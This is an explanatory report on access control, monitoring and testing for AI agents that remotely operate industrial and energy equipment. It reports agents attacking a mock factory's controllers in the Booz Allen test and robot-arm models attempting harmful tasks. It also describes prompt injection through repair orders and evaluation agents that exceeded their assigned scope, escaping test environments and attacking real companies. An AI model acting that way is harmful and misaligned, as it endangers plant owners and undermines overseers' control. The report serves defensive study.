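# Access control and monitoring for AI agents that remotely operate industrial and energy systems

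## How industrial systems are operated remotely and where AI agents come in

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. It opens and closes breakers in substations, runs pumps at waterworks, holds turbines at speed and sets how fast grid batteries charge. Engineers have long run much of this equipment over remote connections, since a pipeline or power grid has too many sites to staff. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents began to use these connections too. An AI agent is software in which a model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses its own steps and carries them out through tools.

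Access control determines who may connect to industrial equipment and which commands they may send. Monitoring tracks what they do once connected. The rules for both were developed for people and for programs that do the same thing every time, and an AI agent is neither. How much this matters depends on the safeguards between the agent and the machine.

### One command, from desk to machine

Suppose an engineer wants a distant grid battery to deliver 40 megawatts (MW). Her laptop has no direct connection to the battery, so she first logs in to an intermediate system, or jump host, a guarded computer that remote users must pass through to reach OT. Her login opens a session, which is a period of access by one identified party, with a start, an end and a record. She then opens the operator screen, called a human-machine interface (HMI), and enters 40 MW as the setpoint, the target value that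 a controller has to hold.

The screen is connected to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, a central server that gathers readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in September 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required. The engineer's 40 MW setpoint travels over fibre, radio or satellite to a controller at the site, a small industrial computer that is either a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a remote terminal unit (RTU).

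The local controller runs a control loop. A sensor measures the battery's output, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and calculates a correction, and an actuator makes it. Then the sensor measures again. In a water works the actuator might be a valve. At a battery it is the power conversion system, the bank of inverters that turns direct current from the cells into alternating current for the grid. The readings also go back to the engineer's screen, where the engineer watches the output settle at 40.

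Real sites have many more components. Energy Global's *Emerson supports operations for India’s largest BESS deployment*, a trade-press version of a supplier's announcement from July 2026, describes a 3.55 gigawatt-hour battery at Khavda in Gujarat. SCADA software and controllers connect its power conversion systems, battery management systems (which look after the cells), high-voltage switchboards and grid-facing RTUs. Together, these have millions of data points.

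Control loops can also nest, with an outer loop setting the target for an inner one. According to NIST, their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Whoever sends setpoints from a remote desk is in effect the outermost and slowest loop, and the equipment below will carry out a bad setpoint unless a local limit stops it. One such limit is a protective relay, which can trip a circuit on its own programming without instruction from the control centre. Designers also usually make OT fail to a known safe state, in which equipment can be left without causing harm, when a component breaks or the link goes down.

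### Levels and zones

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort a plant's devices into layers by how close they are to the physical process. The version below follows CISA's joint government guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The right-hand column applies the model to a battery.

| Level | What sits there | At a battery site |
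|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, actuators | Temperature sensors, breakers, inverters |
| 1 | Local controllers: PLCs, RTUs | The site controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process: SCADA, HMIs | The SCADA server and operator screens |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production management, historians | The archive of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Trading, billing, maintenance planning |

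Owners then divide the network into zones along these lines and put firewalls between them. NIST advises rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot connect directly to anything at Level 2, 1 or 0. Many owners add a buffer network, called the demilitarized zone (DMZ), between the business side and the plant side, and commonly place the intermediate system there. A stricter option is the unidirectional gateway, or data diode, which passes traffic one way only. An outward-facing diode lets readings leave the plant but blocks incoming traffic.

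Firewall rules between neighbouring levels control which connections are allowed, but they don't check whether the value in a permitted message is a good one. This limit of zoning matters a great deal for agents. The engineer's 40 MW setpoint travelled from a business network to Level 1 without breaking any rule because each hop was approved. A setpoint of 400 MW, or of 40 MW at the wrong hour, would have taken the same route.

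### Safety first, patches late

The main security worry in an office is that someone will steal or corrupt data, while in a plant it is that someone will get hurt. NIST puts human safety first in operational technology (OT) and protection of the process next, and it warns that even a momentary stop may be unacceptable where an office would reboot. It also holds that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", which rules out some ordinary office practices. For example, locking an account after a few wrong passwords makes sense for email, but at a control console during an emergency it could cause an accident.

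The same priorities make patching slow. Both the vendor and the plant's owner have to test an update before it is installed, the owner has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and some systems then have to be revalidated. Others run operating systems that no longer receive patches. According to NIST, OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and many sensors and actuators at Level 0 have no means of authentication. Security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that interrupting a physical process to close a security hole has consequences of its own, so the people who run the process need a central role in deciding how AI is used.

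An owner who cannot quickly harden a twelve-year-old controller has to protect the path to it. Security therefore depends heavily on the intermediate system, the firewalls and the credentials, and adding a new kind of remote user matters more in an industrial system than in an office. A supplier can also replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, while owners must wait weeks for a maintenance window to update the controller.

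### What makes software an agent

Suppose a rack of battery cells is running hot. Under fixed control logic, an engineer has already written a rule that disconnects the rack above a certain temperature. The same reading always gives the same result, and she can test every branch of the logic before the site opens.

A narrow predictive model, by contrast, is trained on past readings and estimates that the rack's cooling fan will fail within the month. The estimate may be wrong, but people have already decided what to do with it, typically adding it to a maintenance list, so the model only supplies a value.

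An agent responding to the hot rack might pull up the alarm history, search the manual, check the weather forecast, lower the site's setpoint and open a repair order. No one specifies this sequence in advance, and on another day the agent might change the order or leave the setpoint alone. CISA and its partners note in the guidance that LLM engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. Turning off the randomness would only partly help, because an agent that reads free text, logs and manuals can encounter far more inputs than anyone could test.

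Industry usage is looser than this. The agencies define AI agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts autonomous actions using AI or machine-learning models, which includes systems without a language model. Their survey of AI techniques even includes ladder logic, the decades-old rule format of PLCs. When a company announces "AI" in a power plant, it may therefore mean any of the three things above, and each raises a very different access question.

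Response time limits where an agent can be used. The agencies caution that AI systems may not meet the strict timing that OT requires. An LLM that takes several seconds to respond cannot run a control loop that closes in milliseconds, and it would be a poor replacement for a protective relay. It can work in the slower outer loops, where people now choose setpoints, draw up schedules and sort alarms.

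### Four degrees of authority

What an agent may do there varies, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

- Reading data. The agent takes in measurements, alarms and logs, and produces summaries or records. Nothing in the plant changes as a result of its output alone.
- Advising a person. The agent recommends an action, and an operator who agrees carries it out with her own hands and her own login.
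- Acting after approval. The agent prepares a command and a person releases it, but the command then goes out over the agent's connection.
- Acting alone. The agent sends commands that take effect without anyone releasing them one by one. Fixed limits may still stand in the way.

For access control, the important distinction is between agents that advise and agents that act after approval. An agent that reads or advises can work entirely on copies of data outside the plant, even behind a data diode. An agent that acts, with or without approval, needs a network path into the plant and credentials that let it change something. Security practitioners call this privileged access, meaning access that lets its holder change how a system runs. Marketing tends to blur this distinction, because "human in the loop" can describe both an operator who reads a suggestion and one who clicks "approve" on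 a command that is ready to be sent.

Advice can still cause harm, because LLMs sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, and an operator who acts on one makes the same mistake the agent would have made. But a trained operator can check other instruments before acting.

An AI agent's degree of autonomy depends on what its owners connect it to rather than on the underlying model, so the same model can advise at one site and act alone at another.

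### What companies have deployed

Nearly all the public evidence about deployment comes from companies describing their own work. Before equipment makers began to announce agents in any number, machine learning was seen as an aid to operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, is typical of that view. It describes more accurate forecasts, and decision-support systems that give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster. A November 2024 white paper from NERC, which writes the mandatory reliability rules for the North American grid, dates from the same period.

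By mid-2026 the word "agent" was widely used, though often for software with little more authority than earlier tools. *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (Emerson, 2026) announced five agents for power and water plants. One follows start-up sequences. If a steam turbine stalls while starting, the company says, the agent can identify the cause and send the operator a recommended fix in seconds, where a manual search might take hours. Another ranks alarms when hundreds arrive at once. The others look for failing equipment, trace root causes and monitor how well control loops perform. According to Emerson, all five only analyse and recommend, and operators "always retain command". The time savings are the vendor's own figures for products it was still planning to release in phases.

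The largest count comes from China. ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) reports that Zhang Yansheng, head of information technology at the state-owned group China Energy, told a press conference that the group had deployed more than 100 agents that run on its own language model. Power generation accounts for 41 of them, and the group has approved 25 uses in that sector for wider rollout. Zhang also cited a 91.8% cut in daily manual tasks at one large coal-fired plant and a 6.7% productivity gain at a fully automated coal mine. These figures are the operator's own, and they cover driverless trucks and mine automation as well as agents. The most important missing figure is how many of the 41 power generation agents can change a setpoint and how many only draft reports.

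Some systems have moved closer to the controls. China Daily's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) opens with a plant manager who typed a plain-language instruction into an energy management system, saying that urgent orders were due the next afternoon, production should come first, and the batteries should charge in the morning while power was cheap. The system produced a complete schedule within seconds. If the manager then checked and released the schedule, the system acted after approval, but if the schedule went straight to the equipment, the system acted alone on a two-sentence brief. These are quite different products for someone designing access controls, even though the manager's experience of them might be nearly identical.

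Other announcements give little detail beyond the word "agent". *Global debut* (Willis, 2026), a promotional launch notice, presents SigenAgent, from the solar and storage manufacturer Sigenergy, as an "all-domain intelligent energy agent" and as the company's move into agentic AI. That description does not show which of the four degrees applies. A launch notice is also weak evidence of what customers have switched on, though it is decent evidence that manufacturers now see the word "agent" as a selling point.

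The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up the studies that precede new grid connections and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). In an interview with Larson, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that conventional controls have to be sound before plants add AI. He ties the use of AI in power plants to trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. Siemens Energy sells control systems, but his argument fits the path described above, because an agent's command can be no safer than the controller that receives it.

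Based on these accounts, AI agents that read data and give advice seem common, at least among large operators and suppliers. In some places, agents plausibly also act after approval. None of the accounts clearly describes an agent that acts alone on large plant, but that doesn't show that none exists.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Governments have so far responded mainly with advice. The most complete is the guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre on 3 December 2025. The US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also joined. BP and several security vendors, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, contributed.

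The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and that it neither imposes requirements nor overrides existing legal duties. A grid company subject to mandatory rules on remote access must still follow them. The guidance covers machine learning, LLM-based systems and AI agents across critical infrastructure, and its advice can also be applied to older statistical and rule-based automation.

The agencies place predictive machine-learning models at Levels 0 to 3. Some modern controllers at Level 1 already run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads, and models at Levels 2 and 3 flag early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and support operators' decisions. According to the agencies, LLMs are typically found at Levels 4 and 5, in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies also list AI agents at these levels,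 as tools for improving business processes.

That is a description of typical use, and it would be a mistake to read it as a ban on LLMs lower down. It has also dated quickly. Emerson says that its agents are embedded in the operators' own control, alarm and maintenance workflows, which is Level 2 territory, and it said so less than eight months after the guidance came out. (Whether an LLM drives any particular one of the five is a separate matter.)

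A more basic problem is that the levels classify software by where it runs, while the harm it can cause depends on where its commands take effect. An agent hosted in a business network is at Level 4, but if it is allowed to send setpoints through the intermediate system, its decisions take effect at Levels 1 and 0.

The agencies come closest to a prohibition when they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", chiefly because they can fabricate convincing answers. "Safety" here has the narrow engineering meaning of preventing physical harm to people or property. Choosing how much power a battery should sell at six o'clock is not ordinarily a safety decision in this sense, so the warning does not cover most setpoints.

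The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant to the AI system and give it no standing access inward. If an AI system needs a new remote path, that path should go through the existing DMZ or jump host, as it would for any other new piece of OT. The agencies also advise on human approval, logging, what to ask of suppliers, and falling back to operation without AI.

The guidance works through two examples, and the AI has an advisory role in both. In one, a company assesses whether to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. In the other, engineers monitor a maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, but they offer principles and no worked example for an agent that sends its own commands. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards are written broadly with office IT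 in mind.

### Twenty batteries and one agent

In an invented case, a service company looks after 20 battery sites for their owners. Each site can deliver 80 MW, for a total of 1,600 MW. Sites of this size are not unusual. POWER Magazine's *First Year in Operation* (2026) covers Caballero, a real Californian battery rated at 100 MW and 400 megawatt-hours, enough for four hours at full output.

The service company runs an AI agent on its own computers, outside the sites' networks. The agent monitors charge levels, temperatures, alarms and power prices for all 20 sites and sends each site a new setpoint every five minutes, which adds up to 5,760 setpoints a day across the fleet. Each setpoint passes through an intermediate system to the SCADA server and then to the site's local controller, which drives the inverters. No person approves the individual setpoints before they are sent. An operator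 doing so would have to approve one every 15 seconds on average.

Five minutes is ample time for an LLM, so the timing does not rule out this arrangement. However, the job does not strictly need an agent. A conventional program could forecast prices, calculate the best schedule and send the same 5,760 numbers. On a quiet day, an observer at the SCADA server might be unable to tell whether an agent or a conventional program was sending them.

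The difference would show when something goes wrong, for example when one site reports a charge level that cannot be right. The conventional program follows whatever branch its developers wrote for bad data, perhaps holding the last setpoint and raising an alarm. The agent may do the same. Or it may compare the reading with the neighbouring sites, conclude that the sensor is faulty and carry on with its own estimate, or try a small discharge to see what happens. Any of these could be what a good engineer would do, or a mistake that no one had thought to guard against.

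A mistake at one site affects 80 MW. But a single agent serves the whole fleet, so faulty reasoning that applies at every site could affect all 1,600 MW in one five-minute round of setpoints. If the batteries can charge as fast as they discharge, switching every site from full output to full charging in one round would shift the grid's balance by 3,200 MW.

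## What is known about how agents behave in industrial settings

Experiments can partly show how an agent would respond to something like an impossible charge reading. Researchers have begun to test agents on industrial work, mostly in simulation, and one consulting firm has tested them against real controllers. These tests give a fair idea of what agents can do, but a much poorer one of how often a deployed agent would send a bad command, which is what an owner most needs to know.

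### Behaviour not fixed in advance

A conventional control program is a function in the mathematical sense. Let *x* stand for everything the program reads from the plant, including any past readings it keeps, and *u* for the command it sends. Then *u* = *f*(*x*). An agent needs more terms:

*u* = *g*(*x*, *c*, *r*, *e*, *v*)

Here *c* is the agent's context (its instructions, the recent conversation and any notes it has saved), *r* is what its tools have returned, *e* is a random draw and *v* is the version of the model. When the state of the plant does not determine the next command, the agent's behaviour is not fixed in advance, because the other terms can change it and the owner cannot list all their possible values.

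An LLM agent can respond differently to the same request because its output is sampled at random. The model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every candidate and then drawing one. A different draw early in a response can lead to a different tool call, after which two runs may have little in common. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* covers a September 2026 experiment in which the company Robocurve connected three models to a pair of robot arms and asked for five dangerous actions, 20 times each. When asked to put a power bank into a pot of water, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused once and tried to do it in the other 19 trials.

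An agent's context and memory change from hour to hour even when the plant does not. For example, an operator might tell the battery agent on Monday to ignore temperature alarms from one site during maintenance, and the agent might save a note. If the note is still there on Thursday, after maintenance has ended, the agent may discount a real alarm.

Tool results matter because each step depends on what the last one returned. A weather service may time out, a search may bring up the wrong page of a manual, or a sensor may give a misleading reading. *Narrow and Deep*, a 2026 paper on an LLM agent for an industrial air-handling plant, explains that the plant keeps air very dry, mostly below 5% relative humidity, where its humidity sensors are unreliable. Its operating rules therefore give priority to the dew-point sensors. An agent that didn't know this could ask for the humidity, get a normal-looking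 number and act on it.

The data an agent reads can also contain hidden instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. An LLM receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a repair order or a supplier's manual as a command. Someone who can write to a field that the agent reads might steer it without logging in. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an op-ed in Eurasia Review, lists a legitimate industrial assistant responding badly to manipulated information as one way a plant could be harmed, alongside deliberate attack and ordinary automation error.

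Model updates replace *g* itself, so the same readings may lead to different commands even though the agent keeps its login, instructions and network path. This is most like a new operator working under the old one's name. Whether the owner is notified depends on the vendor. The plant can also change while the model stays the same. CISA and its partners list OT process models that drift over time among the significant risks of using AI in these environments.

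An owner can reduce most of these sources by turning down the randomness, clearing the memory after every round, keeping the model at one version and giving it no free text. Each step also makes the agent less useful, and an owner who took every step as far as possible would end up with something close to a conventional program.

### Unpredictable and unbounded

An agent is unpredictable if its owner cannot tell which command it will send next, and unbounded if nothing outside it limits which commands can take effect. An unpredictable agent can still be bounded, just as the roll of a die is unpredictable but always between one and six.

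The air-handling plant shows how an owner can limit what an unpredictable agent does. The plant is a real installation with a commercial chiller and desiccant unit, run by an ordinary PLC. *Narrow and Deep* describes the safety layer that every command from the agent passes through, which uses the same code in every run. The code checks whether the agent may write to that point, then whether the value is within the permitted range, then whether a person has written to the plant recently. Finally, it applies the guard that the plant's own software uses for automated setpoint changes, which includes absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes.

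A fixed check of this kind, or command gate, would greatly reduce the worst case for the 20 batteries. Suppose it accepts only values between 80 MW of charging and 80 MW of discharging, and lets each site change by at most 10 MW per five-minute round. The agent could still output any number, but the largest change across the fleet in one round would fall from 3,200 MW to 200 MW. A complete swing from discharging to charging would take 16 rounds, or 80 minutes, which would give someone time to notice.

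An agent can cause harm even when each of its commands is within the allowed limits. For example, it could empty the batteries at noon in permitted steps of 10 MW and have nothing left to sell at the evening peak.

The limit also has to be enforced outside the model. An instruction that forbids anything above 80 MW is only part of the agent's context, and a later document or random variation in the model's output may override it. The model's own caution is no more reliable. In the robot-arm experiment, the two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials on four of the five dangerous tasks. On the fifth, stabbing a baby doll, Fable refused all 20 times and Astra made no safety refusals. According to Tom's Hardware, the testers asked directly, without tricking the models into complying. Fable completed only 34 of its 80 attempts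 and Astra 60 of 97, and a pair of $2,999 arms is very different from a power plant. Still, an owner has little evidence that the model will decline a dangerous command.

### Tests on maintenance and grid studies

In most tests on industrial work, agents produce an answer or a plan but do not operate equipment. The best documented is *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a maintenance benchmark whose authors are mostly at IBM. Its simulated environment is based on a data centre's four chillers and two air-handling units. Agents can search 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders from 11 years and 53 records of how such machines fail. Over 18 months, the researchers and a group of reliability engineers wrote 141 tasks, of which 99 need a single specialised agent and 42 need several to exchange data.

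In one task, the agent must forecast the energy that Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The power readings for the days before are all zero because the chiller was off. A good agent notices this and replies that the data cannot support a forecast. An agent that returns a plausible figure fails the task, and the same failure to recognize unusable data would matter when a battery reports an impossible charge level.

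Patel and colleagues ran seven models under two arrangements. In the first, a supervising agent calls on the specialist agents as the work proceeds. In the second, a planner writes out all the steps and a separate component carries them out. The second is attractive for access control because a person or a program can inspect the whole plan before any of it runs. Another LLM scores each run from 0 to 1 on whether the agent completed the task, fetched the right data and verified its result. The researchers also measure how much the wording of the agent's steps overlaps with that of a reference solution. These methods are sensible for grading open-ended answers, but they do not yield a failure rate per command.

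The later paper *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 467 scenarios in six domains and gives more detail on where agents go wrong. It reports that failures cluster in tasks that involve counting across many documents, correlating data from several sources, or working out which pieces of equipment are connected when no record states it directly. The battery agent correlates data from several sources when it compares a suspect reading with those of neighbouring sites.

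*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a power-grid engineering study to carry out from start to finish. The agent gets grid data, simulation tools, limits on the actions it may propose and a limited number of validation checks. In the pilot, it has to search a standard 39-node test grid for dangerous N-2 contingencies, which are pairs of components whose simultaneous loss would overload the rest. The researchers ran four LLM agents, three on local machines and one through OpenAI's service, alongside conventional scripts.

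The most useful feature of this design is a hidden evaluator that recomputes the physics and scores the agent's report against the result. An agent therefore cannot gain points by confidently describing a check it never ran, whereas an LLM judge reading the same description might well accept it.

*Grid-Mind* (2026) covers another kind of study, in which a grid company works out whether its network can take a proposed new plant. The agent reads a connection request written in plain language, runs simulations using eleven tools, and approves or rejects the request based on the violations they find. The test covers five models and 50 scenarios, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, which makes them about two years older than what a supplier would install in late 2026.

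Tests of this type are becoming more common. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) and *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) also appeared in June 2026. Analysis is the natural place to start, since a wrong study does no harm until someone acts on it. But good results on analysis tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will perform when it sends setpoints, because in a study the agent can see the whole case and try again, while a battery changes output as soon as the command arrives.

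### Tests on plant control

Fault handling comes closer to live operation. When a pump fails or a pipe clogs in a chemical plant, operators have some time to move the process to a better state before automatic protection shuts it down. A shutdown is usually safe but expensive. Several groups are testing whether LLM agents can find a way to avoid it in the time available.

An early attempt, *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), gave agents a simulated mixing unit with eight valves and a clogging fault. The agents could test actions on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant. The study covered only one fault in one small unit, so it shows that the approach can be built but provides little evidence about its reliability.

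*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design in which the LLM is a "constrained supervisory planner" that proposes recovery actions. A separate validator, which can apply written rules or run a simulation, must check every proposal before it reaches the equipment. The tutorial also lists response time among the constraints on deployment. One research question in a related paper, *From Detection to Action* (2026), is whether agents can find effective corrections "within a reasonable time span".

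The most detailed of these simulated plants, in *OperAItor* (2026), makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. The model has 113 variables, eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, each with one pump on standby. It also has 11 safety instrumented functions, which are automatic protections that work independently of the agent. With no agent, 18 of the fault scenarios end in a plant stop, for a combined loss of $399,000, or about $22,000 a stop, under the benchmark's assumed prices. Avoiding such losses is one reason a plant owner might want an agent.

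The researchers compare five ways to validate the agent's actions:

- no validation;
- a second LLM as judge;
- a trial run on a digital twin;
- fixed rules on which actions are admissible;
- the same fixed rules with a projection of the action's consequences.

An LLM judge may catch many bad actions, but it cannot guarantee that any given command will be blocked, because its behaviour is not fixed in advance. Fixed rules can provide that guarantee, but an action that satisfies them now can still cause trouble ten minutes later, which is why it helps to project the action's consequences. A digital twin can also find delayed problems, to the extent that the simulation matches the plant.

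Even without validation, this plant's safety functions still limit the agent, because they can shut the process down. A shutdown protects people and equipment, but it doesn't help an owner who wanted to avoid one.

All of these simulated plants are limited to the faults their builders put in. Real operators also encounter mislabelled valves and sensors that someone swapped years ago without updating the drawings. Among these tests, only the air-handling plant is real, and its agent operates commercial equipment behind a strict safety layer.

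### The Booz Allen test

On 6 October 2026 the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of AI agents on real industrial equipment. In this test, unlike the others, the firm told its agents to attack. It had built a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant. The testers gave the models the network boundaries and some general direction, but no engineering documents or OT guidance.

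*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents met their objectives in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model went from a breach at the outer edge of the network to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another scenario, an agent found a robotic arm, obtained administrator rights and moved it. When one approach failed, the models often found another (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, 2026).

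The most important finding for access control is that a single SCADA gateway held live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all 14 and change what the operators saw on their screens. An agent's reachable actions, meaning every command its credentials and network paths allow, can therefore extend far beyond the job its owner intended. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, so much of this traffic would have looked like ordinary operation.

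Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint protection slowed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. That setting is an inexpensive example of the bounds described above.

The test has serious limits. People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so it did not show how an agent behaves when acting alone. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the setting, and nobody has yet independently replicated the work, as Eurasia Review notes. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade-press account, reports that the firm used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them. Booz Allen calls the results preliminary, and the consequences at a real site would depend on the site's architecture,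 equipment and mechanical safeguards.

The test measures what a model can do when told to attack, and a battery agent has no such instruction. The result still matters because a successful prompt injection or a stolen account could supply one, and the model would already be able to carry it out.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used a Claude-based agent to reproduce attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In May 2026, the security firm Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government networks in which commercial AI, mostly Claude, identified a water-sector management interface as a possible way into operational technology (OT). Help Net Security reports no evidence that the attacker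 reached the control systems.

### Agents outside their assigned scope

In several cases in 2026, agents told to break into assigned targets during cybersecurity evaluations went beyond those targets. None of these cases was an industrial deployment.

In the best-known incident, in July, AI under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier AI as the Attacker* (2026) treats the incident as a sign of how far AI has moved from assisting hackers to doing the hacking itself.

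Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, across three incidents, that had compromised real organisations. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), published by the partisan outlet Blaze Media, describes the incidents. In four of the six runs, the model found evidence that its target was real and continued. In another incident, the model considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. The testing company Irregular, whose practice networks mistakenly had live internet access in some of these cases, has not published a total across its clients, so outsiders cannot calculate an overall rate.

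The testers had described the agent's scope in words, but the network allowed more than that, and in a few runs the agent used that extra access. A service company relies on the same kind of wording if it tells its agent to manage 20 sites but gives it a credential that also opens a twenty-first. These runs do not imply that a battery agent will start attacking neighbouring systems.

Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If that rate applied equally to every run, a test of 300 runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including at least one such run.

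### What testing can prove

Suppose an owner tests the battery agent in *n* trials, each a single command, and sees no bad commands. Let *p* be the failure rate, the chance that any one command is bad, and assume for now that *p* is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

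Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the owner can say that the failure rate is under 1%. But the agent sends 5,760 setpoints a day, or 172,800 in a 30-day month, so a 1% failure rate would mean 1,728 failures a month.

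| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Bad commands a month at that bound | Time the fleet takes to send that many commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,728 | 75 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 173 | 12.5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 17 | 5.2 days |
| 518,400 | 0.0006% | 1 | 90 days |

To show that an agent sends fewer than one bad command a month on average, the owner needs an upper bound of 1 in 172,800 on the rate of bad commands. This takes about 518,000 trials, three times 172,800, without a failure. An agent right at that bound would still send at least one bad command in about 63% of months. If one failure occurs during the test, the same claim requires roughly 820,000 trials.

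At ten seconds a decision, one hundred copies of the agent could complete 518,000 simulated trials in under 15 hours. Scoring the trials is harder than running them, because no team of engineers can review half a million setpoints. The scoring has to be automatic, and a scorer that misses bad commands makes the agent look better than it is. A scorer that recomputes the physics, like the hidden evaluator in the grid benchmark, can catch an overload, but it is less likely to catch a setpoint that is within physical limits but makes poor commercial sense.

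The assumption of independent trials is also doubtful, because one agent chooses for the whole fleet. If it misreads the price forecast, it may send 20 bad commands at once. Ninety days without a bad command are therefore better counted as 25,920 rounds than as 518,400 separate trials. By the same rule, they would show only that bad rounds happen less than once a month.

The trials also do not show how agents behave in conditions unlike those tested. For example, a simulation built from last year's data is unlikely to include a kind of heatwave the site has never had. The trials are even less informative about prompt injection, because an attacker searches for an input that works. Testing an agent on half a million ordinary inputs therefore puts no upper limit on how often an attacker will succeed.

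Finally, the bound on *p* applies only to the version of the model that the owner tested. An update may raise or lower *p*, and the old version's clean trials do not show which, so the count starts again from zero. If the supplier updates the model every two months, an owner who relies on 90 days of live trials would never complete them on a single version.

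## Identity and authentication: who or what is logging in

Authentication is the step in which a party proves that an account belongs to it. When an engineer logs in, the site's owner can predict a good deal about what she will do, because she has the same training and judgement she had the day before. The owner can predict much less from the battery agent's login, which stays the same even when a model update changes how the agent behaves.

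Access rules also have to specify how to classify an agent, because different duties apply to each class. An agent might count as a person because it reads alarms and chooses its own steps, as a program because scheduling software could do the same job, or as an extension of whoever started it, like a remote desktop tool. The binding rules for the North American grid have separate categories for people and programs, and an agent fits neither well.

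### Access "by a person"

Those rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves in the United States. They protect BES Cyber Systems, the computer systems whose loss or misuse could quickly harm the high-voltage grid, or Bulk Electric System (BES). Some of their strictest requirements apply only to access defined as Interactive Remote Access. The following comparison shows the older definition of that term and the final draft of a revised one, which appears in NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024).

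| Element | Older definition | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person who initiates the access | A person who initiates the access |
| Means | A remote access client or similar technology, over a routable protocol | A two-way routable protocol |
| Starting point | A device outside the owner's electronic perimeters that is not an intermediate system | Anywhere except a system behind one of the owner's perimeters |
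| Destination | Not specified | A system behind a perimeter, a system reached by converting to a non-routable protocol, or a management interface |
| Excluded | System-to-system process communications | The same |

A routable protocol, such as the Internet Protocol, can carry traffic from one network to another. The electronic perimeter is the logical border around the protected systems.

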